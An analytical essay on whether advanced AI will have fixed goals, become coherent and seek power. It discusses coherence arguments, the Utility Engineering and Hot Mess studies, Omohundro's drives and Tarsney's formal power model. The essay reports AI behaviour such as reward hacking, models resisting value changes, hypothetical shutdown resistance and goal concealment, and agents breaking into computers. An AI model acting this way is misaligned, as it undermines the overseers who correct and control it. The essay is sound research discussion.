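People don't seem to have fixed final goals, and Häggström himself says it is open to debate whether we have final goals at all. He attributes our changing goals to confusion about what we want, rather than to greater intelligence. He may be right, but humans are the most general intelligence we know of, and if we lack a fixed goal, it is fair to ask why an artificial intelligence should have one. A system with conflicting goals would have its own reasons to resolve the conflicts. We can't tell from the paperclip thought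 experiment which goals would prevail, or whether the result would be any better for us.

Häggström also mentions an idea he credits to Armstrong, that a system's goals might change for a while and then become stable. If almost any goal could be stable, the orthogonality thesis would hold in practice. If only one could, every superintelligence would end up with the same goal. If the number were somewhere in between, developers would have some choice, and they would need to start the system with goals that would develop into the right stable ones.

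### Knowing what is right and doing it

Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true. This is the view that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Parts of this are fairly popular among philosophers. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Forty-one per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements bring motivation with them. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

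He also argues that internalism wouldn't help. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice but feel no pull to behave well. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but denies that the professor's statements about right and wrong are genuine moral judgements. A superintelligence could therefore say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and the internalist would conclude that its statement wasn't a genuine moral judgement. Defining moral judgement this way wouldn't make the superintelligence any safer, just as counting only sincere promises as real promises wouldn't make dishonest people more reliable.

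This seems right, and it makes Häggström's Tall Order even harder to meet. The Tall Order requires that moral knowledge cause good behaviour in any sufficiently intelligent machine, which is a much stronger claim than the one in the survey.

Dung's reply to the human examples is weaker. He suggests that people revise their goals, while a superintelligence might not, because our real final goals are biological drives, such as those to breathe and eat, which nobody revises. Yet people have starved themselves to death for political causes. Perhaps they never stopped wanting food and wanted something else more, but then their strongest goal wasn't a biological drive. His other suggestion, that people and AI systems may differ, is easier to defend.

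Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not be good for humans. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far less efficient at that than other arrangements of the same matter. He suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence would use almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure but leave the Milky Way to humans.

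Häggström doubts the Tall Order but won't rule it out, so he treats it as lowering the risk. For example, if it had a 20 per cent chance of being true and would remove all danger, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would fall to 8 per cent.

### Rewards that lead nowhere

So far this is mostly philosophy about imaginary machines. Dung also looks at how developers build real ones. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward function, the rule that turns the system's behaviour into a score. They can choose more or less any rule, Dung argues, and train the system to become excellent at scoring by it. (The rewards can't be too rare, or the system never finds out what earns them.)

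Some systems have become very good at scoring under rules that make little sense. In one boat-racing video game, OpenAI's program learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Its skill did not prevent this pointless circling. Dung concludes that reward and skill are independent in such systems, which would be an observable version of the orthogonality thesis.

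The evidence is good, but it supports only part of the thesis. Developers can freely choose the reward, but it needn't become the system's goal. Dung avoids this problem by defining a goal as just a certain pattern of behaviour. That definition suits the boat, which only collected points. It is harder to apply to a system that meets situations unlike those in its training, because several different goals could fit everything it has done so far.

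The boat also had only one narrow skill. Dung says it is an open question whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A reward for circling in a video game won't teach a system law or chemistry. To learn those, a system needs tasks that involve them, so there may be some limits on which rewards can produce broad ability, and therefore on which goals result. But the limits could be loose, because a program rewarded for winning lawsuits has to learn a great deal of law but can do so without learning to care about justice.

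Dung's argument doesn't clearly extend to systems that learn in other ways, either. He cites the view that a system that only learns to match examples can't have goals. Today's language models get most of their knowledge from predicting text and then go through reinforcement learning, so it isn't obvious which kind of system they are. If predicting text gives them no goals, any goals they have must come from the later training, and whether that training makes them pursue anything consistently is an empirical question.

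## Do more capable systems become more goal-directed?

Some researchers think any sufficiently capable system will come to pursue goals consistently, almost regardless of how it is trained, mainly because inconsistency wastes resources. If they are right, goal-directedness, the degree to which a system steers towards particular outcomes across situations, follows from intelligence.

Suppose a travel-booking program has reserved a room at the Astoria. It prefers the Bristol to the Astoria because the Bristol is cheaper, the Carlton to the Bristol because the Carlton is nearer the station, and the Astoria to the Carlton because the Astoria has better reviews. Changing a booking costs €5, and the program will pay that for each improvement. So it moves to the Bristol, then to the Carlton, then back to the Astoria, and has spent €15 to end up where it began. Philosophers call this cycle a money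 pump, and after a hundred rounds the program has spent €1,500.

The program couldn't fall into this trap if it gave each hotel a number and always chose the highest. The Bristol's number would have to be higher than the Astoria's, the Carlton's higher than the Bristol's, and the Astoria's higher than the Carlton's, which is impossible. The coherence argument generalises from cases like this:

1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
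2. A sufficiently advanced AI system won't make such choices.
3. So it will act like an expected-utility maximiser.

People who use the argument usually add that such a maximiser will want resources and resist being switched off.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion has almost no content. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that exact history of behaviour above every other. The booking program perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to going round the three hotels forever and 0 to everything else, and a rock maximises one that gives 1 to lying still.

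In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. We could restore a connection by restricting what the utility function can be about. If it can only cover hotels and money, the booking program is clearly failing. But then we have assumed that the system cares about hotels and money, when the argument was supposed to show that capable systems care about something.

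In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, defends a weaker claim, that a system that already has something like preferences has a reason to remove the contradictions between them. That seems right, but the force could be weak or push in an odd direction. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular because it prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

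### The egg and the wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. People in AI safety often say that mathematical theorems prove it, and he went through the theorems they cite. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

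- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

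The theorem doesn't mention losing money. Other cited results concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. One theorem on Thornley's list covers both choices and avoidable losses, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

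A gap can look exploitable too, but a simple policy prevents the exploitation. The owner of the egg has no preference between it and the album, so she might swap. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she might swap again and end up a dollar poorer. The policy is never to take anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the reduced egg to the album.

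The same policy would also stop the booking program, but at a cost. After leaving the Astoria for the Bristol, the program would have to refuse the Carlton, which it likes less than the Astoria, even though it prefers the Carlton to the Bristol. So there does seem to be some pressure against circular preferences and little or none against gaps. (Thornley is more sceptical. The most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps.)

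Even if Thornley is right that advanced AI systems needn't become expected-utility maximisers, they could still be dangerous. An agent that can't choose between an egg and an album may well prefer two eggs to one, and money would help it buy the second egg.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and also concluded that it fails, although he thinks we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from the way it fails. One obvious weakness is in the second premise, because an agent with circular preferences loses money only if somebody offers it the right trades in the right order. If that almost never happens, the agent has little reason to change, and checking every preference against every other takes time it could use for something useful. People can be exploited in many ways, for example by casinos, and still run companies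 and governments.

### From a thermostat to a mining empire

A more practical argument is that people will build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this argument to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Developers can make a system goal-directed deliberately, as the makers of Auto-GPT did when they gave ChatGPT internet access and let it work through a task on its own. Goal-directedness can also emerge when developers train a system on complicated tasks, because it helps with those tasks.

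The goal-directedness that buyers want may not be the dangerous kind. Grace imagines a series of devices for keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The first is an ordinary thermostat. A better one also opens and closes the windows. A system much further along the series rebuilds the house, buys research, influences the local culture and sets up a vast mining empire. Only a system near that end has a reason to control everything, because a true maximiser takes every opportunity that raises its score.

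No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, since the calculations are too hard. Grace calls any system that falls short of this a pseudo-agent, and thinks weak pseudo-agents might do most of what customers need. A cleaning robot could follow a huge number of rules like "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house it was designed for, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy houses, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

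Grace also argues that if maximisers tend to do things their owners hate, people will avoid buying them. She compares buyers to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The market would then favour systems that are goal-directed enough to be useful but not so goal-directed that they cause the buyer too much trouble. She concedes that these systems would probably still be more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

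This is a good reply to the claim that economic pressure leads all the way to a drive to control everything. It gives less reassurance about how far along the series the market will go. In one future Grace sketched in 2022, customers mostly wanted systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn one thing into another without trying to change the world. Since then, developers have started selling agents that write software on their own, and long tasks need some persistence. If an agent is fixing a bug and the test server is down, it can give up or find another way. If training rewards only finished work, the agent learns to find another way. It might do so only within the task, as a good employee would, but which workarounds it will try depends on what else the training rewards or punishes.

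On this account, goal-directedness and capability rise together because developers are trying to increase both. That gives some support to step 3 of the argument about power, the claim that a highly intelligent system will have goals. But the step then becomes a prediction about what developers will do, and they could choose to do something else.

### Services and a scientist

The engineer Eric Drexler described one alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A business would use many separate AI services instead of one agent that runs it. One service would translate documents, another would design parts, and others would write software or check the results. Each would do a limited job and then stop, and people would decide what to do with its output. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligence could, including developing better AI, without any single system pursuing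 long-term goals of its own.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system would have no goals in the world and wouldn't try to please anybody.

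Both proposals show that a system with great intelligence but no goals of its own is at least conceivable. For example, a system could predict the weather perfectly without preferring one kind of weather to another.

Such systems might not stay non-agentic once people used them. A short program could prompt the Scientist AI with "What is the best next step towards winning this contract?", carry out the answer, report what happened and prompt it again. The combination would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself isn't one. Somebody could likewise link Drexler's services together and let them run.

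Commercial pressure would encourage developers to make AI systems more goal-directed. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one. The approvals alone take more than eight hours, and a competitor who skips them will finish sooner. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a related argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), adding that agents can become more intelligent than passive tools because they can choose what data to collect and what to calculate.

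As a partial answer, Bengio's group proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. An ordinary agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. The Scientist AI would have to judge agents' actions quickly and with little compute, but it wouldn't have to compete with the agents. However, the agents would still exist, and the method works only if everyone with a dangerous agent uses it.

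### Parrots and property rights

Researchers have also tried to measure whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results.

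They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average score *μ* and a variance *σ*², because the same model may answer differently on different occasions. The probability that it picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

P = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If a parrot has an average score of 1, a kettle has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

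The scores fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, the chance of finding a circle like the one with the three hotels fell below 1 per cent. Random choices would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are circular. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

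Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also less willing to have their values changed in future. But they were more strongly opposed than less capable models to outcomes that gave an AI power through force. They moderately liked other kinds of power, and this didn't change with capability. If more capable models simply wanted more power, we would expect their preference for both kinds to rise.

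The main criticism is that these are only stated preferences, which can change with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model which appears to value some nationalities above others may deny it when asked directly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about cultural values were highly unstable when the format changed. Averaging over the two orders of the options also hides one kind of instability, because a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time and so looks indifferent, even though the outcomes don't affect its answer.

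Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" also prevents it from reporting a gap in its preferences, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues treat the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete, but a model could answer decisively in this format and still have such gaps. Thornley's test would be to add a small bonus to one option and see whether the model then prefers it.

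The consistency is probably real, since random answers wouldn't fit a single ranking so well, but it's less clear what it means. A model trained on a great deal of text about what people like and dislike should be able to rank 500 outcomes consistently, just as a good novelist can keep a character's tastes the same throughout a book. Larger models' rankings also resembled each other more, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlaps. They reject the idea that the models are merely parroting, because the preferences fit together too well. But consistent preferences don't show that a model would act on them, and even the painting question only tests what the model says it would do.

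### Twenty-four passes out of thirty

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question. When an AI model fails, does it keep failing in the same way, as it would if it were competently pursuing the wrong goal? Or does it fail differently each time, like a person who is a hot mess? They ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into two parts:

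error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the model's error, or how far its average result is from the right one, and variance is the random part, or how much its results scatter around their average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "incoherence".

For a programming task with one test, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the model passes 24 times out of 30, its average is 0.8 and its total error is 0.2. The consistent part of the error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the remaining 0.16 is random, so the incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80 per cent.

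| Passes out of 30 | Total error | Consistent part | Random part | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 97% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

With a single test, the incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it is highest for the model in the table that almost never fails and zero for the one that always fails.

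The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. The arithmetic in the table can't explain this alone, because on the programming tasks the error also rose with the number of actions.

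Long reasoning might just be a sign of a hard question. To check, the researchers compared each model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were considerably more random. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the randomness might come from the questions and be little evidence about the models.

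The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions stayed about as random or became slightly more so, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models, with at most five million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, the consistent part of their error shrank faster than the random part, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

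Further evidence comes from a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted a single set of goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is interesting as a record of 11 people's opinions, but it hardly measures actual intelligence or coherence.

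Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The sharpest reply is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong user RobertM. He argues that the technical sense of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one, because a model that makes extremely few errors could pursue a goal very effectively even if most of those errors were random. He also says that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

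In the discussion of RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also admitted that parts of the summary overstated the implications, and revised it. But they defended the results on size, pointing out that two of the three kinds of evidence, the small trained models and the survey, showed incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. Those two kinds are the weakest, and for actual language models it is fairer to draw the researchers' more cautious conclusion that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent.

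Random errors matter less if they can be corrected. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter but doesn't reduce consistent errors. An agent can't average four attempts at sending an email or deleting a file, but it can often check its work before acting.

A capable system could also be quite incoherent and still pursue a goal effectively. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. By this estimate, a system with a capability of 100 that wasted 70 per cent of it would still bring 30 to its goal, more than a perfectly coherent system with a capability of 20.

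The study also avoided tasks in which training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that in such cases the consistent part of the error would dominate as models improve, because the models would get better at doing what they were wrongly trained to do. The finding is therefore no reason to worry less about badly chosen rewards.

### Consistent about what?

The two studies measure different kinds of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's answers to different questions fit into one ranking, and find that they do so more as models grow. Hägele and colleagues, who don't find that larger models are more coherent, test whether a model's failures at the same task resemble each other. Both findings can be true, just as a student might know exactly which careers she prefers and still make a different careless mistake every time she takes the same mathematics exam.

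They come closest in the safety questions. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was one of the most variable in their data, so it isn't typical. But it shows that a model can lack a settled answer on a subject where people who worry about AI expect a capable agent to have a firm preference.

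Neither study directly measures goal-directedness. A model could rank outcomes perfectly without doing anything to bring them about. Hägele and colleagues split errors, but an agent that always reached its goal, despite any obstacles, would be as goal-directed as possible and make no errors to split. A better test would be to give an agent a goal, keep changing the obstacles, and record whether it still steered towards the same result.

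## Is power useful for almost any goal?

Step 4 of the argument is that if an AI system steers consistently towards some result, power would help it get there, almost whatever the result is. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He points out that the robot can't play if somebody switches it off, so it will try to stop them. More computing power would improve its game, so it will try to break into other machines. It will also protect its goal, since a robot that no longer cared about chess would win fewer games. He concludes that, unless its designers are very careful, it will behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

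*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Designers could try to counteract them, but Omohundro doubts that simple barriers would work, because a capable system would treat a barrier as another problem to solve. For example, a system given a revulsion towards changing its own code might build a second system to do the improved calculations.

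Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence. He identified five things that would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He also gives exceptions to each, which people who cite the thesis often omit.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
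|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent can do more for its goal if it is still around | A copy with the same goal can carry on |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will then work for what it wants now | Others may only make deals with an agent that has visibly adopted the goal of keeping its promises |
| Better reasoning and more knowledge | It will make better decisions | Learning takes time, and it may have good advisers |
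| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
| Resources | Almost any project needs matter and energy | Rivals have already taken them, or acquiring them costs too much |

Even the ability to reason better isn't always worth having. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

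Even a modest goal could lead an agent to keep using resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking. Each check would add less expected utility than the last, but an expected-utility maximiser would continue unless another action had higher expected utility. He adds that this happens only if checking has no relevant downside, so a small penalty for using resources would stop it.

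None of this reasoning depends on ambition, pride or fear of death, so it would still apply if LeCun and Pinker are right that machines have no lust for power.

The chess robot would even give up power if that led to more chess, whereas a person who loved power for its own sake might not. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of Omohundro's argument, suggests that a criminal system might agree to add obeying the law to its goals in order to avoid imprisonment. Self-protection could also lead it to spread copies of itself over a wide area, so that losing one would matter less. Self-protection can therefore make a system more obedient or harder to control, depending on its situation.

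### Three claims and a bank robbery

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people run together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three, which for power come to this:

1. Power would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
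3. They will probably pursue it to the point where, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, with catastrophic results.

In his definition, Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, using the word "implying". Several later writers define instrumental convergence as the first claim alone, but the argument about catastrophe depends on the third.

People don't pursue everything that is useful to them by every available means. Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control over all of humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most of us find world domination unappealing, not just because we expect to fail.

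Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*, using an example that doesn't depend on scruples. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. We can't infer that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful to have.

Someone who worries about AI could answer that the robot has no scruples and no other use for its time. This is fair for Omohundro's chess robot, which cares only about chess. *AI prediction case study 5*, an appraisal of Omohundro's paper, calls expected-utility maximisers "totalitarian" because they ruthlessly squeeze out anything their utility function doesn't explicitly include, and it counts this as a reason a system might not want to become one. But this answer makes the argument depend on the system lacking the scruples that stop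 most people from robbing banks, which doesn't follow from its being intelligent or from money being useful.

### How misaligned is misaligned?

Carlsmith's version of the argument tries to fill this gap with misalignment. As Thorstad presents it, it has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
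3. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in ways that have a large impact.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow a government to promote it. For its misalignment to be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that the amount it could feasibly get would outweigh that loss.

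Suppose an AI values the loss of human control at −1,000 and each paperclip at 1. It will accept the loss to gain 1,001 paperclips. Suppose a second AI values the loss the same way, but values each additional paperclip less, so that no number of them is worth more than 900 in total. It won't accept the loss for any number of paperclips. Both AIs are misaligned by human standards, since we wouldn't value paperclips that highly, but only the first is dangerous in this respect.

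Thorstad accepts that training often produces goals nobody intended. Researchers rewarded one agent for having as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when it was in a place with plenty of keys. But these were very simple systems, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations.

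Thorstad's other evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this aim, then asked whether it would consider doing the same. It refused, explaining that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering. He concludes that language models understand morality and instructions too well to make the mistakes of a system that follows a simple formula.

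The conversation is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do. OpenAI's agents could presumably have explained why breaking into Hugging Face's computers was wrong, but they broke in anyway. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, point out that a system with undesirable goals may have reason to hide them. We would therefore expect a reassuring answer from both a well-meaning system and a deceptive one.

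*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes Carlsmith's view that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". An agent that behaves in unintended ways because its objectives are bad will therefore generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power, even if those objectives aren't monstrous. This is a good argument for Thorstad's second claim, that misaligned agents will often pursue some power. It doesn't establish the third, because other things are often not equal, as in the bank robbery, where scruples outweigh the usefulness of the money.

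So Thorstad is right that the argument needs a further premise about how badly the AI's goals go wrong. He hasn't shown that the premise is false, and he doesn't claim to. Someone who thinks training will leave an AI more or less indifferent to human control can still accept Carlsmith's conclusion, but they need evidence about training, which instrumental convergence doesn't provide.

### Drawing goals out of a hat

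Tarsney, also a philosopher, thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and tries to state it exactly. He asks what we can predict about an agent's choices if all we know about its final goals is that it has some.

Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes at the ends of the branches. Each plan for moving through the tree gives every outcome a probability. He calls such a set of probabilities a lottery and assumes the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

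Then he draws the agent's utility function at random. We can picture this as a machine that writes a number between 0 and 1 next to each outcome, subject to three conditions. It treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the numbers between outcomes gives a result as likely as the original. Every range of numbers has some chance of coming up. And there is no chance that every outcome gets the same number, because an agent indifferent to everything would have no goals.

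On this approach, power is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. One position gives more power than another if it allows every lottery that the other allows, and at least one more.

For example, suppose an AI agent is in charge of a piece of land that will become an orchard, a car park or a lake. It first picks one of four permits, and each permit leads to a different second choice. We don't know what the agent wants, so the table shows two possibilities. The easy-going agent values the orchard and the lake at 1 and the car park at 0. The fussy agent values the lake at 1 and the other two at 0.

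| First choice | Second choice | Easy-going agent can expect | Fussy agent can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit A | Pick the orchard or the car park | 1 | 0 |
| Permit B | Pick any of the three | 1 | 1 |
| Permit C | Rule out one; the other two get a 50 per cent chance each | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permit D | Favour one, which gets a 60 per cent chance; the other two get 20 per cent each | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Permits A and B are a ranked pair. An agent with permit B can do anything it could with permit A, and can also choose the lake. If a randomly drawn agent likes no two outcomes equally, the lake will be its favourite one time in three, and then it will choose permit B. Otherwise either permit lets it have its favourite, and we can suppose it tosses a coin. So it picks permit B two times out of three. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is always more likely than not to choose the option with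 more power in this sense.

Sometimes the prediction is much stronger. Suppose permit E selected one of the three outcomes at random, with equal odds. Any agent that liked one outcome more than another would prefer permit B, because it could always do better than a random selection. In general, if the more powerful position lets an agent shift the odds a little further in every direction, an agent with random goals is practically certain to choose it.

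Survival fits this picture fairly well. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which gives it the same lottery over outcomes as if it were dead, and it normally has other options too. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney is less sure about money, energy and computing power, because the assumption that they help with every possible end is an idealisation.

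### Veto or favourite

Permit C gives the agent a veto, and permit D lets it support a favourite. Neither allows everything the other does, so they are unranked. The easy-going agent should take the veto because it only wants to avoid the car park, while the fussy agent should take permit D and support its favourite.

For other agents, the choice depends on the middle outcome. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*, then

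permit C is worth (1 + *m*)/2, and permit D is worth (3 + *m*)/5.

Permit C is better when *m* is more than 1/3. If every value of *m* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, two agents in three will choose permit C. But Tarsney's three conditions don't determine how likely each value is. A machine would meet all three whether it nearly always produced fussy agents or nearly always produced easy-going ones.

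Tarsney proves that no ranking covering every pair of options can reliably predict what agents with random goals will do. This applies even if we invent a score that ranks the two permits, for example by averaging how likely the agent can make each possible event. Most real choices are probably more like C and D than like A and B, since gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. A politician who takes over a ministry gains influence over its policy but loses the freedom to criticise it in public, so we can't predict whether she will accept the job if we don't know what she wants.

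### When nearly everything is on offer

The problem with permits C and D disappears if permit B is also available. An agent with permit B can bring about any outcome with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power. No other permit can be worth more to an agent, whatever it wants, and an agent that likes no two outcomes equally will strictly prefer permit B to C and D.

An agent may even risk its worst outcome to get permit B. Suppose an application for B can fail, leaving the agent with that outcome, and permit C is the safe alternative. If the agent's middle outcome is worth 0.5, it can expect 0.75 from C, so it should apply for B if the risk of failure is below 25 per cent. If the middle outcome is worth 0.1, the agent should accept any risk below 45 per cent, and if it is worth 0.9, only a risk below 5 per cent.

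Nobody can bring about any outcome they like, but power that comes close is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or the downsides of seeking it are very large. If future AI agents instead live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power is risky, he thinks we may learn relatively little about them from the thesis.

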